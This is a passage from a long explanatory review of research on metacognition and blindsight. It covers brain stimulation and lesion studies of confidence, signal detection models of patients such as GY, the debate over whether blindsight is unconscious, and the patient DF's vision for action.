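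Bor and colleagues have the better case about the original finding, which depends heavily on scores that the measure could not estimate reliably. But their own first experiment is weak evidence that no effect exists. It compared 12 people who had prefrontal stimulation with 12 controls, and samples of that size would miss even a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) about four times in ten.

In a later preregistered study, *DLPFC-PPC-cTBS effects on metacognitive awareness*, Martin, Lane and Hsu (2023) stimulated three places in each person on different days. Stimulation had no detectable effect on the original task, but it lowered metacognitive efficiency when people judged illusory shapes, whose edges the brain fills in between notched discs. This happened only when the pulses went to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The researchers suggest that this area supplies expectations, which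 matter more when the picture is incomplete. They analysed 21 people, fewer than they had planned.

Other experiments have had varied results. In a 2016 experiment that both sides of the dispute discuss, Rahnev and colleagues found that stimulating dorsolateral or anterior prefrontal cortex improved insight. Shekhar and Rahnev (2018) delivered pulses while people were forming their confidence. Pulses to the dorsolateral area lowered confidence in general, while pulses to the anterior area improved metacognitive ability, but only in the later part of each block of trials. They proposed that the dorsolateral area reads the strength of the visual evidence and passes it to the anterior area, which "matches it to a level of confidence of what is being seen", as Shekhar put it in Georgia Tech's *I Saw That. Brain Mechanisms Create Confidence About Things Seen*.

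Mattes and Soutschek (2025), in *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias but not mentalising*, passed a weak electric current through the upper middle part of the frontal lobes, which made people less confident but no less accurate and no slower. In *Prior Expectations Bias Confidence Judgments Through Parietal Alpha‐Band Modulation*, magnetic pulses to the right parietal cortex, further back in the brain, reduced the effect of people's expectations on their confidence but left meta-d' unchanged. A brain process can evidently influence how sure people feel without influencing what they answer, but these results do not show that the process distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

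Even if stimulation clearly reduced insight, that would not show that the brain has a dedicated monitor. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes an artificial neural network that makes decisions and estimates its confidence in them. Random noise in the network's first layer lowered its d' and raised its confidence, as pulses to the human visual cortex had done in one experiment. Noise in its second-to-last layer reduced meta-d' more than d', the pattern that Rounis and colleagues reported. Standard signal detection theory can also explain both patterns. Another possible explanation is impaired working memory. According to *Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity in a concurrent visual discrimination task*, giving people something else to manipulate in memory impaired their judgements of their answers but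 not the answers themselves. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is known to be involved in working memory, so disrupting it might reduce insight by making people forget how clear the picture was.

Surgeons can make more exact lesions in monkeys. *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex But Not Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) reports that macaques with damage to the upper dorsolateral prefrontal cortex became worse at judging their own memory. Macaques with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, did not, but they had trouble adapting when the rule of another task changed. Since each lesion spared what the other impaired, general harm from surgery cannot explain the result. However, this double dissociation separates judging one's memory from updating a rule, not from remembering. It shows that the upper dorsolateral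 region contributes to insight about memory, which is also evidence against the view that prefrontal cortex monitors only perception.

### Insight without accuracy

All these studies looked for good performance with poor insight. *Blind Insight* (Scott, Dienes and colleagues, 2014) looked for the reverse. It analysed 450 people who had taken part in artificial grammar experiments, in which volunteers study strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then decide whether new strings follow the same rules and rate their confidence in each decision. Among those who did no better than chance, confidence was still higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones.

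If someone performs at chance overall but is right more often when sure, their unsure answers must be right less often than guesses. Suppose someone gets 50 of 100 two-choice questions right and is sure of 50 answers, 30 of which are right. Only 20 of the other 50 are right, so the person would do better by reversing every answer they doubt. This can't happen in someone whose evidence is uninformative if confidence is either a direct translation or a noisy readout of that evidence.

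In a second-order model, confidence can distinguish right answers from wrong ones even when choices are at chance. For example, if a person chooses at random, then receives separate evidence with a d' of 1 and says "sure" whenever it agrees with the choice, they will be sure after 69% of their right answers and 31% of their wrong ones, although only half their answers are right.

Scott and colleagues selected people on some of their answers and tested them on the rest, to avoid mistaking people who knew something but had bad luck for people who knew nothing. If all 450 people could get 60% right in the long run and each answered 60 questions, selecting those who scored no better than chance on 45 of the questions would pick out about 38 people who had been unlucky. Their confidence would be informative because they did have knowledge. But they would get about 60% right on the remaining 15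 questions each, which is nearly five standard errors above chance. The people Scott and colleagues selected stayed at chance on the remaining questions.

Some of them may still have had a little knowledge, too little to detect, but it would hardly have made their confidence more accurate. Under direct translation, someone with an accuracy of 52% who says "sure" half the time will say it after 51.1% of right answers and 48.8% of wrong ones. In 2,000 answers, that gap is only about as large as its standard error, so slight hidden knowledge is unlikely to produce a reliable group effect.

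A strong preference for one response is a more awkward possibility. Someone who calls nearly every string grammatical will get about half of them right however much they know, and their doubts about their answers may be justified. Selecting people by d', which takes response preferences into account, handles this problem better than selecting them by percentage correct.

Selection alone therefore does not explain blind insight, and the finding favours models in which confidence draws on some evidence that the choice does not use. This evidence need not come from a separate faculty. A single process that keeps accumulating evidence after the choice could produce the same result, because the person would answer before the useful information arrived. The result is also a group average from one unusual kind of task, and it does not identify any individual who has insight but no ability.

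### One monitor or several

If the brain had one faculty for self-monitoring, people who judge their own performance well on visual tasks should also do so on memory tasks. Within vision, this ability seems to carry over from one task to another. Fleming and Dolan describe an experiment by Song and colleagues in which people judged the tilt of one set of stimuli and the contrast of another. Metacognitive accuracy was correlated across the two tasks (r = 0.71), though task accuracy was not (r = 0.05).

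Some studies find that metacognitive accuracy in vision correlates with metacognitive accuracy in memory, and others do not. Measurement noise may account for some of the disagreement. If the M-ratio for each task had a test-retest reliability of 0.42, which Rahnev found with 400 trials a day, the two scores would correlate at only about 0.42 even if both depended on the same ability. Small studies would often fail to detect a correlation of that size. A correlation would not prove that the ability is general, because people might judge their answers on both tasks by how easily they came to mind.

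Brain imaging suggests that people have both general and task-specific monitoring. Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018), in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, scanned people while they chose either the brighter of two items or the one they had studied earlier. Both tasks used words and abstract shapes, which removed one of the differences that had confounded comparisons between dots and words. In some blocks people rated their confidence, and in others they pressed whichever number the computer highlighted, so the researchers could separate brain activity related to judging confidence from activity related to pressing buttons.

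Researchers trained a program to distinguish high from low confidence using patterns of brain activity during two tasks. In a network along the midline of the frontal lobes and towards the back of the brain, patterns learned from one task also distinguished confidence levels in the other. In the anterior prefrontal cortex, the patterns were specific to each task. A general signal would let someone compare very different decisions, such as whether to trust their eyes or their memory, while a specific one would let them identify which ability to work on.

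This only partly fits the lesion study. If the anterior prefrontal cortex has one pattern of activity for confidence in memory and another for confidence in sight, damage there should have impaired both kinds of judgment, but the seven patients judged their memory normally. Perhaps other regions can support confidence in memory, or the lesions missed the parts that matter. Activity can also accompany confidence without producing it. Fleming and colleagues say that their case for separate systems still needs patients who judge their perception well and their memory badly.

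Some monitoring never leads to a judgement. Fleming and Dolan describe a patient with a large injury to the left prefrontal cortex who did the Stroop task, naming the ink colour of words that spell other colours. Such conflicts slow people down and make them more careful. The patient adjusted as healthy people do, and recordings showed the usual electrical response to conflict, but the patient could not report any change in how much effort the task took. The injury had taken away only the ability to report difficulty, which the brain still detected and responded to.

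## Correct guesses about unseen things in blindsight

Researchers largely agree that people with blindsight can guess correctly about things they say they cannot see, but disagree about whether the patients really see nothing.

### The injury and the surviving pathways

The largest group of fibres from the retina leads to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, which passes signals to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. Each hemisphere's V1 handles the opposite half of the visual field, so a person who loses the left V1 goes blind on the right in both eyes.

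Other routes from the eye to the brain survive the injury. Lawrence Weiskrantz, the Oxford psychologist who named the condition, writes in *Blindsight revisited* (1996) that the retina sends fibres to ten targets in the brain, and that the routes outside the main one to V1 contain five times as many fibres as the auditory nerve. One of these routes runs through the superior colliculus in the midbrain and then the thalamus to visual areas beyond V1. Some cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus also survive and connect directly to those areas, including V5, which responds to motion.

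These routes seem to matter more than how much of V1 a patient has lost. *Voxel-Based Lesion–Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia* (2025) compared brain scans of 39 patients with their performance on up to three tests of vision in the blind field. The extent of V1 damage did not predict performance. Patients with damage to V5 did badly on all three tests, especially at detecting motion, but some patients with an intact V5 also had no remaining vision in the blind field.

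DB, the first patient psychologists studied closely, had damage to his right V1 and reported seeing nothing on his left. In 1974 Weiskrantz and his colleagues flashed a light there and asked DB to move his eyes to where he guessed it had been. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, his eye movements matched the light's position only weakly. When he pointed with a finger instead, the match was very clear, especially for larger targets. He could also tell an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance, and did better with larger figures.

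GY, the blindsight patient researchers have tested most, lost nearly all of his left V1 in a traffic accident when he was eight. Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, describes an experiment in which GY had to say which of two 0.6-second intervals contained a black circle that flashed three times. When he knew where in his blind field the circle would appear, he was right on 98% of trials at one position and 97% at another, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

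Sceptics first looked for ordinary explanations, such as light straying into the healthy half of the visual field. In reply, Weiskrantz points to the natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Patients cannot detect a light that falls exactly there, so the light does not stray, yet they reliably detect the same light in the blind field around it. Another suggestion was that small islands of V1 had survived. This may be true of some patients, and nobody has mapped DB's injury properly because he has metal clips in his brain. But GY could follow a moving target with his hand throughout his blind field, and a brain scan while he viewed moving stimuli there showed activity in V5 but none in V1.

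Most people with V1 damage have shown no blindsight when tested. In *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients*, twelve patients guessed about lights, shapes and faces in their blind fields, and every score fell between 44% and 55%. Weiskrantz suggests that the injury often spreads to neighbouring areas that would otherwise receive signals by the surviving routes, and that detecting blindsight depends on using stimuli that suit the patient. GY's detection of a patch of light, for example, was at chance when the light came on gradually and almost perfect when it came on slightly faster.

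### Two types of blindsight

Some patients feel that something happened in the blind field, though they deny seeing it. Weiskrantz called this type 2 blindsight, and kept the name type 1 for correct guesses without any awareness. The patient GY shows both types. In one experiment he watched a moving spot and used two keys to report its direction and two to report whether he had any experience of it at all. With fast, high-contrast spots he often reported some awareness. When the spot was slower than about 15 degrees of visual angle per second, he reported none but still judged its direction well. Lowering the contrast also sharply reduced his reports of awareness, while his accuracy stayed high.

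In *The Riddoch syndrome*, Zeki and ffytche (1998) tested the same patient and found that his ability to discriminate stimuli correlated with his awareness of them. We would expect this correlation if a single signal produced both his answers and his reports of awareness.

### One faint signal and a cautious criterion

Suppose, in the terms of signal detection theory, that a faint light raises the evidence in a patient's brain by one standard deviation on average (d' = 1), and that he says "seen" only when the evidence is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average for a blank screen. That threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the average for a light, so he says "seen" on about 7% of trials with a light and 0.6% of blank trials.

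Now the experimenter shows a light in one of two intervals and asks which one. The patient no longer needs a criterion, because he can pick the interval that produced more evidence. The difference between the two amounts averages 1 in favour of the correct interval. Each amount has a standard deviation of 1, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. He picks the right interval 76% of the time, because 76% of a bell curve lies below the point 1 / 1.41 = 0.71 standard deviations above its mean.

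| Criterion (standard deviations above the blank average) | "Seen" when the light is there | "Seen" when the screen is blank | Right in yes-no test | Right in forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 62% | 76% |
| 2.5 | 7% | 0.6% | 53% | 76% |

Every figure in the table is based on the same faint signal. The patient in the bottom row denies seeing 93 of every 100 lights and is hardly better than chance in a yes-no test with equal numbers of lights and blanks, but he guesses well. He might have a weak conscious impression that he is unwilling to call seeing, but an experimenter could easily conclude that he has unconscious sight.

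The criterion in the bottom row is realistic. It is 2.0 when measured from the midpoint between the two averages, and Phillips reports that GY's criterion was about 2 when he answered yes or no and about 0 in forced choice. The example also roughly fits GY's guesses about the black circle. At one position he scored 98% in forced choice, which implies a d' of 2.9, and with a criterion of 2.5 the model predicts that he would report awareness on 66% of trials. He did so on 65%. At the other position, where he scored 97%, the model predicts 56% and he reported awareness on 62%. Two results are too few to confirm the model, but neither requires an unconscious signal.

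### Sensitivity in two kinds of test

If a person with blindsight has a single signal and a cautious criterion for reporting it, their sensitivity (d') should be the same in forced-choice and yes-no tests. (The usual formula gives a value √2 times larger for a two-interval test, because the person has two samples to compare, so researchers correct for this.) In *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?*, Azzopardi and Cowey (1997) tested this by measuring one patient's sensitivity to the same stimulus in both tests, separately from his criterion. His sensitivity was significantly higher in forced choice than in yes-no detection, which a stricter criterion alone cannot explain. Healthy people showed no such difference.

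A year later, in *Blindsight and visual awareness*, Azzopardi and Cowey compared still and moving targets. GY's sensitivity to stationary black-and-white stripes was higher in forced choice at all four contrasts, but his sensitivity to moving bars and dots was the same in both tests. The cautious criterion could therefore explain his denials about motion but not about still patterns.

Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same advantage for forced choice in two macaques with damage to V1 on one side. Faint stimuli in the healthy half of the monkeys' visual field did not produce this advantage, so faintness alone does not explain it.

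The sceptical account can still hold if the criterion varies between trials. The formula for d' assumes a fixed criterion, so random drift in the criterion adds to the variation in the evidence and makes the person look less sensitive than they are. With a true d' of 1 and a criterion that varies with a standard deviation of 1, the yes-no test would give 1 / √(1 + 1) = 0.71. Forced choice would still give 1 after the correction for two samples, because it needs no criterion. Azzopardi and Cowey proposed this explanation themselves in 2001 and found that the order of GY's answers was consistent with it.

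Phillips adopts the explanation and adds that the √2 correction has failed in some studies of healthy people. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply that such failures often come from assuming the two bell curves have equal width. Azzopardi and Cowey avoided this assumption by collecting several levels of response, and the correction then held in GY's healthy field and for motion in his blind field. Proponents of a drifting criterion therefore need to explain why it would drift only for still patterns.

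Phillips suggests that GY has too little past experience of still things in his blind field to keep his standard steady. Michel and Lau suggest that he has no conscious experience of them on which to base that standard. No direct evidence supports either explanation. The finding about sensitivity is harder for sceptics to explain than GY's denials, but in humans it rests on very few patients. It also shows only that GY processes still patterns unusually, not that he processes them unconsciously.

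### Phillips against Michel and Lau

Phillips argues that people with blindsight have conscious vision that is severely degraded and different in kind from normal vision, so they hesitate to call it seeing. If so, their reports should depend on how the question is worded, and they do. In one experiment, when GY was told to press a key if he saw a bright white stimulus, he responded almost only to stimuli near the centre of his view, where some V1 had survived. When told to press if he was "aware of something", he responded to the same stimuli across large parts of his blind field. Another patient, EY, was densely blind when asked what he saw, but had a practically full visual field when asked what he was aware of. In the experiment with the black circle, GY said that he was "seeing a lot".

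Defenders of unconscious sight often point out that patients can do equally well in the blind and healthy fields while reporting awareness only in the healthy one. Phillips replies that equal scores don't show that the experiences are the same. A colour-blind person and someone who cannot recognise shapes may both read a traffic light correctly, one from the position of the lamp and the other from its colour. GY's experience in his blind field may be so different that he applies a stricter standard before reporting awareness there.

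In another test, GY had to choose the place where a pattern had *not* appeared. At high contrast he wrongly chose the pattern's true location 62% of the time, almost as often as when he was trying to find it (64%). Some researchers take this to mean that the information was unconscious, since he could not use it to avoid the pattern. Phillips suggests that a strict criterion could explain this result too. GY may have chosen the place with the stronger signal, as usual, and switched to the other place only when he was sure he had seen something, which would rarely happen with a strict criterion.

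Michel and Lau accept that patients are aware of some stimuli, but argue that a vague feeling that something is there cannot explain correct answers about what it is. They cite a patient who reported awareness more than half the time but was at chance on four of the five tasks. This counts against the argument, reviewed in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026), that blindsight seems to disappear when researchers replace "seen" and "not seen" with a scale from no experience to clear experience. Patients who choose the middle of the scale may be reporting only that something happened, which would not explain their correct guesses about its shape or direction.

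Their main evidence is a 2011 experiment by Persaud and colleagues, who showed GY weaker stimuli in his healthy field so that he did equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials in the healthy field and 3% in the blind one. If d' really was equal, the single-signal model requires his criteria for the two fields to differ by 1.7 standard deviations within a single session. Michel and Lau point out that healthy people find it hard to keep different criteria for different places, and that GY's reports of awareness also vary within his blind field when contrast, speed or location changes, without matching changes in his accuracy.

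Michel and Lau propose two criteria. A response criterion governs what a person says, and rewards or instructions can shift it. A perceptual criterion governs whether a signal in the visual system becomes an experience. In blindsight, both could be very strict. The patient would then say "not seen" because he had not seen anything, even though the signal was strong enough to guide a guess. As evidence that perception itself can shift a criterion, Michel and Lau cite illusions such as one in which sounds change how many flashes people see. They also cite experiments in which altering the activity of V1 neurons in mice made the animals more or less ready to respond, with little effect on sensitivity.

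Phillips already answers this proposal in his paper. He doubts that a perceptual criterion exists and thinks one signal with one criterion is the simpler theory. He also argues that patients' reports are affected by wording, response options and motivation, which are much more likely to change what people say than what they experience. But he accepts that independent evidence for a perceptual criterion would remove the advantage of simplicity, so the illusions and the mouse experiments are directly relevant to his argument. They may not apply to blindsight, though, since changing one word changed GY's reports. Michel and Lau suggest that the word "aware" may have let GY report cues such as his own eye movements.

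Brogaard and Gatzia also defend unconscious sight in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*, arguing partly that forced choice removes any effect of the criterion for reporting a stimulus as seen. Phillips can accept this, because forced choice shows that GY's brain has information about the stimulus, and the dispute is about whether he experiences the stimulus when he says he does not.

Michel and Lau end by asking what evidence could persuade someone that a patient had lost awareness but kept sensitivity. If every difference in criterion is treated as a difference in willingness to report, no experiment that equalises sensitivity could show this. Sceptics would then have to say what else a loss of awareness would look like. Their opponents have a similar difficulty explaining how a patient with very faint experiences and a strict standard for reporting them would behave differently from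 a patient with no experiences.

### An outdated model of one's own vision

Ko and Lau (2012), in *A detection theoretic explanation of blindsight suggests a link between conscious perception and metacognition*, propose that the criterion is so strict because, after the injury, the brain fails to update its record of how strong and how variable its visual signals are. On this theory, blindsight is a failure of metacognition, in which the brain judges damaged vision by the standards of healthy vision.

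A patient with blindsight could fail to report lights because he still uses the criterion he had before the injury. Suppose that before the injury a light raised the evidence by five standard deviations, so the best criterion was halfway, at 2.5. If the injury weakens the signal to one standard deviation and the criterion stays at 2.5, he will say "seen" on only 7% of the trials with a light. The best criterion would now be 0.5, but he has not learned that his signals have changed.

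The theory also aims to explain why patients' confidence is low, why it poorly predicts which of their answers are right, and why they are less sensitive in detection tasks than their forced choices suggest. Ko and Lau's computer simulations reproduced this pattern qualitatively. Ko and Lau think the updating probably depends on the prefrontal cortex, which damage to V1 might affect from a distance. Evidence from surgery and brain stimulation is too mixed to settle that part of the theory.

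GY's bets in Persaud and colleagues' experiment are consistent with poor monitoring. He was as willing to bet on his answers in the blind field as in the healthy field, so he seems to have known that his blind-field guesses were generally good. But his high bets matched his correct answers less well in the blind field, even after years of such studies. Phillips objects that the rules made it best to bet on every answer, so the bets may not have measured insight. Michel and Lau reply that this incentive, like a general dislike of losing money, should have affected both fields equally.

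Researchers have also tried to produce blindsight in healthy people by disrupting the visual cortex with magnetic pulses. Lloyd, Abrahamyan and Harris (2013), in *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight*, objected that the pulses might merely make people more cautious about saying "seen". Peters, Fesi and colleagues (2017), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation to visual cortex induces suboptimal introspection*, asked people to compare visibility instead. Fourteen people viewed two intervals, each of which usually contained a tilted bar, and received a pulse during one of them. They judged the tilt in both and then said in which interval the bar was more visible.

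The pulses lowered d' for the tilt by 1.1 on average. According to the researchers' model, when neither interval contained a bar, an observer who knew that the pulse had added noise to their vision would trust the interval with the pulse less and choose it 43% of the time. An observer who did not know about the noise would mistake its extreme values for a clear view and choose that interval 58% of the time. The volunteers chose it 61% of the time.

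This is weak support for the idea that people judge their perception by an outdated model of it, because the difference from 50% was barely significant (P = 0.046). When both intervals contained a bar and accuracy was equal, people chose the interval with the pulse 52% of the time, which did not differ significantly from either prediction. The volunteers also overrated vision that had become noisier, whereas blindsight patients underrate vision that has become weaker. A failure to update could cause both errors, but Peters and colleagues did not reproduce blindsight in healthy people.

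### Recent patients

Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025), in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, tested eight people with blind areas caused by brain damage. The patients pressed a key whenever they noticed a red target, however faintly, and said whether it was a plus sign or an X. All eight reported at least a few experiences in the blind field, and four did so on more than 10% of trials. One of these four could "sense there was movement" but said they could not see anything. Another described the images as washed out, and a third compared them to a bad signal.

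The researchers also recorded pupil size, blinks and tiny eye movements, which respond to things that people notice. All four patients who often reported awareness showed these responses to stimuli in the blind field, as did one of the four who rarely reported it. That patient might have experienced the stimuli without reporting it, or their brain might have responded without any experience.

These patients show that simply asking people whether they saw something can miss much of their awareness. We can't tell from them whether anyone can guess correctly without awareness, because nobody had to guess about targets they had not noticed. One patient had the reverse problem, reporting more than 90% of the targets in the blind field but naming their orientation correctly only 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. As Michel and Lau argue, being aware that something is there does not guarantee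 knowing what it is.

GY can discriminate far better than his reports of seeing suggest, whether he sees nothing or sees faintly and doesn't call it seeing. The standard visual field test can't reveal this ability because, according to *Preserved motion perception and the density of cortical projections to V5* (2024), it relies on the patient to signal awareness of each light. The test marks GY as blind in places where he can pick the correct interval 98% of the time.

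## Whether unaware abilities get used without prompting

In nearly every experiment on blindsight, including those with GY, a researcher shows the patient something and tells him to guess. Nobody does that in everyday life. An ability that people do not know they have might start an action, steer one they began for another reason, or go unused until someone prompts them.

### A patient who prompts himself

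Philosophers often assume that blindsight patients do nothing with information from their blind field unless someone asks. On this view, a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in his blind field, though he might guess correctly that it was there. In *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness* (1995), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a patient who had trained himself to guess without being asked. Facts about his blind field, such as the presence of an X, would simply come to mind, as the answer to a problem sometimes does. He could reason from these facts and act on them, but he would insist that this was nothing like seeing an X in his healthy field. Block called this superblindsight and did not think any real patient had it.

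Block invented the case to separate two meanings of consciousness. Information is access-conscious if a person can use it freely in reasoning, speaking and acting. A state is phenomenally conscious if it feels like something to be in it. The imagined patient's knowledge of the X would be access-conscious but not phenomenally conscious. Real blindsight is not an example of this, because a real patient finds out about the X only when he guesses.

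The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already suggested, in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), that feedback might teach a blindsight patient to guess when to guess. In his reply to Block, he argued that superblindsight seems to lack experience only because the information in it is so sparse. Dennett thought that if the patient could volunteer a detailed description of a cluttered room in his blind field and act on all of it, we would have little reason to deny that he was seeing the room. A defender of Block could answer that sparse information often comes with experience, since people still see a blur at the edge of vision even though it tells them very little.

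Both philosophers accept that a patient who prompted himself could use the information, but they disagree about whether this would be seeing. Training has brought some patients slightly closer to this ability. Scientific American's *Subconscious Sight* describes a 2006 study in which 12 patients practised daily for three months, guessing whether a flickering grating or a grey dot had appeared in the middle of their blind field. Their correct answers rose by up to 25%, and they generally reported being more aware of the right answer. This fits Dennett's view that awareness grows with ability, although practice may also have made them more willing to say they were aware. They still guessed only when the task required it.

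After decades of testing, DB came closer to Block's imagined patient. In a 2007 study he detected very faint patterns in his blind field 87% of the time and reported some awareness of 80% of them. He said the awareness was unlike vision, "feeling as if a finger is pointing through the screen". But the feeling disappeared when the researchers switched at random between his blind and healthy fields, so it seems to have depended on his knowing where to expect the pattern, which Block's patient would not need to know.

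### Helen and TN

The best evidence that vision without the primary visual cortex can start an action comes from a rhesus monkey called Helen. Weiskrantz removed this area from both sides of her brain, and a year later she still seemed completely blind. Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, recalls that, as Weiskrantz's student, he sat and played with her, rewarding any attempt to engage with him by sight. Within hours she was taking pieces of apple from his hand, and within a week she was reaching for a small flashing light. Seven years later she was running around an arena full of obstacles and picking up peanuts from the floor.

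Helen therefore needed prompting to begin using her vision, but later went after peanuts by herself. Humphrey (1974), in *Vision in a monkey without striate cortex*, concluded that she had kept "ambient" vision, which guides movement through a space, but had permanently lost "focal" vision, which is used to examine things. According to *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey*, she could not recognise faces or food.

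It is unclear whether Helen knew that she could see. Humphrey suspected she doubted it, because she stumbled about as if in the dark when something upset or frightened her. He has since found moments in his films when she seemed to hesitate. At one obstacle she leaned left, then right, then went left. He now suggests that she had access to what she saw, even if it did not feel like anything to her. If so, she was using an ability she partly knew about. But the hesitation is weak evidence, since competing movements could produce it without her weighing any options.

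TN lost the primary visual cortex on both sides of his brain in two strokes, and standard tests found him completely blind. Researchers told him that a corridor was empty and that he would not need his cane. According to Hanover College's teaching page on the case, he agreed reluctantly to walk down it. The researchers had actually filled it with boxes, chairs and other objects. Beatrice de Gelder, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind* that he sidled between a wastepaper basket and the wall, went around a camera tripod and hit nothing. Afterwards he said that he had just walked along the hallway.

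*Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, rates TN's walk above successful guessing as a sign of independent behaviour, because no experimenter set him a task. Nobody asked him to make the detours, but the walk itself was the researchers' idea, and they had to persuade him to attempt it. A single walk also cannot show which cues he used, since some blind people detect large objects by their echoes.

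TN did not rely on this ability in daily life. *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction*, which reports tests seven and a half years after his strokes, describes him as using a cane and needing another person to guide him. His caution was reasonable, because he could not know when his unconscious vision would fail. De Gelder thinks he will depend on the cane until he is convinced that he can see without knowing it.

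Later observations make it less clear that TN is unaware. De Gelder, Humphrey and Alan Pegna report in *On the bright side of blindsight* (2024) that he could slowly detect coloured objects, especially red ones, and said he was fully aware of the colour. Young (2025) describes in *Blindsight colour perception opens up new questions about vision* how a researcher put a red block and a green block on a table and asked him to reach for the red one. TN insisted this was impossible because he could not see any blocks. Asked to try again, he looked down, said "it's here" and picked it up in a single movement. At other times he turned an object in front of his eyes for up to a minute before reporting that its colour had "pierced" his eye.

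In this example, the ability appeared only after a second request. But Humphrey says that TN also comments on colours and movements without prompting, while denying that he has visual sensations. If that description is right, TN somewhat resembles Block's imagined patient. His colour reports suggest that he does have visual experience, which would favour Dennett's view. Informal observations of one man cannot settle this, especially as coloured objects may also differ in brightness. Humphrey suspects that other patients volunteer less because most have damage on only one side of the brain, and what they see in their healthy visual field dominates their attention.

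### Effects on other responses

Researchers can also test blind-field information without asking about it, by measuring how it changes the response to something else. De Gelder's team had a patient press a button whenever he saw a square in his healthy field. A grey square shown at the same time in his blind field made him respond faster and made his pupils constrict more. A purple square had neither effect. The researchers had chosen a purple that stimulates only one type of cone cell, which sends no signals to the superior colliculus, so the result suggests that this midbrain structure carries the information. The unseen square affected an action the patient was already performing but did not make him do anything new.

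People can be influenced by the meaning of a word they cannot see, even when they cannot reliably use that meaning on purpose. In *Blindsight and shape perception* (1998), two people who were blind in the right half of the visual field had to give the meaning of an ambiguous word such as BANK. Just before it, a word such as MONEY or RIVER appeared briefly in the blind field, and this strongly influenced which meaning they gave. But when they had to choose which of two visible words was closer in meaning to the unseen one, they were not consistently better than chance.

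In Phillips and Block's *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, Phillips, who doubts that blindsight is unconscious, adopts a standard from the philosopher Tyler Burge. Burge holds that a perception typically belongs to a person, and not just to part of their visual system, when it is available to "central, coordinating agency". In one experiment, an undetectable coloured patch made healthy people about 25 milliseconds faster at naming a matching colour. Phillips says the patch may just have made the visual system process the second colour more easily. Block emphasises that unseen images can affect people in ways that matter to them. For instance, unseen nude pictures attract or repel attention roughly according to sexual preference. Phillips replies that such effects may be automatic, and that what counts is what the person can do with the information. His standard is useful here even to someone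 who thinks blindsight is unconscious, because it separates being influenced by information from using it.

### Patient DF and the two visual streams

The strongest human evidence of unprompted use comes from DF. In 1988, when she was 34, carbon monoxide from a faulty water heater damaged her brain and left her with visual form agnosia, an inability to recognise things by their shape. She sees colours and textures fairly well and can recognise objects by touch, but she can't tell a square block of wood from a rectangular one with the same surface area.

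DF's movements are much more accurate than her judgements. In experiments published in 1991, researchers showed her a slot set at different angles. Her reports of its angle were almost unrelated to the real one, and she failed when asked to turn a card in her hand to match it. But she could post the card into the slot, and *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* notes that her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it left the starting position. When she reached for blocks of equal area but different widths, she opened her finger and thumb further for wider blocks before touching them. When she tried to show the width with her finger and thumb without reaching, the opening was unrelated to the block's width.

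DF picks things up without anyone telling her to guess their width. Whitwell, Milner and colleagues report in *DF's Visual Brain in Action* that people who knew how poorly she could see were struck by how well she handled objects and moved through cluttered rooms in daily life.

David Milner and Melvyn Goodale explained these results in 1992 with a theory of two visual streams. Both streams begin in the early visual areas at the back of the brain. The ventral stream runs to the lower part of the temporal lobe and produces the perceptions that people can describe. The dorsal stream runs to the posterior parietal cortex, near the top of the head, and guides movements. DF's main injuries are in the ventral stream, and an area of her dorsal stream is active when she grasps things. The opposite pattern occurs in optic ataxia, in which people with parietal damage can describe an object but reach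 for it inaccurately.

This double dissociation is not clear-cut. Most people with optic ataxia misreach mainly for objects they are not looking at directly, and so does DF, whose dorsal stream is also damaged. The contrast is therefore clearest in the centre of the visual field. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, accept that DF's grasping is slightly worse than normal even there. They argue that the dissociation still holds because her width estimates are at chance and the gap between her two abilities is far larger than in healthy people.

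### The dispute over touch

Thomas Schenk challenged the theory in *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF* (2012). People feel an object when they grasp it but usually not when they estimate its size, and DF might use touch to make up for poor vision. Schenk showed her cylinders of three widths in a mirror. When a real cylinder stood where the reflected one seemed to be, her grasp was normal. When nothing stood there, the opening of her hand no longer depended on the cylinder's width. Schenk concluded that DF uses what she feels in one grasp to correct the next.

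Whitwell, Milner, Goodale and others tested this by changing the cylinder in the mirror while keeping the hidden one the same. DF could no longer tell by touch whether her grip had been right for the cylinder she saw, but her grip still matched its width about as well as healthy people's did. Letting her handle an object after each estimate of its width did not improve her estimates. They think a person who closes their fingers on air is miming a grasp, which depends on a conscious perception of the object that DF lacks. Healthy people's grasps also change when there is nothing to touch, and come to resemble their estimates of size.

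Schenk and Hesse (2017), in *Do we have distinct systems for immediate and delayed actions?*, replied that a hidden cylinder that never changes would teach anyone to rely less on sight. This would lower healthy people's scores too, so DF could score in the normal range without having normal vision for action. They also noted that, by one measure, DF's size estimates matched the real size more closely than her grasps did, which makes it hard to use the study as evidence of two separate systems.

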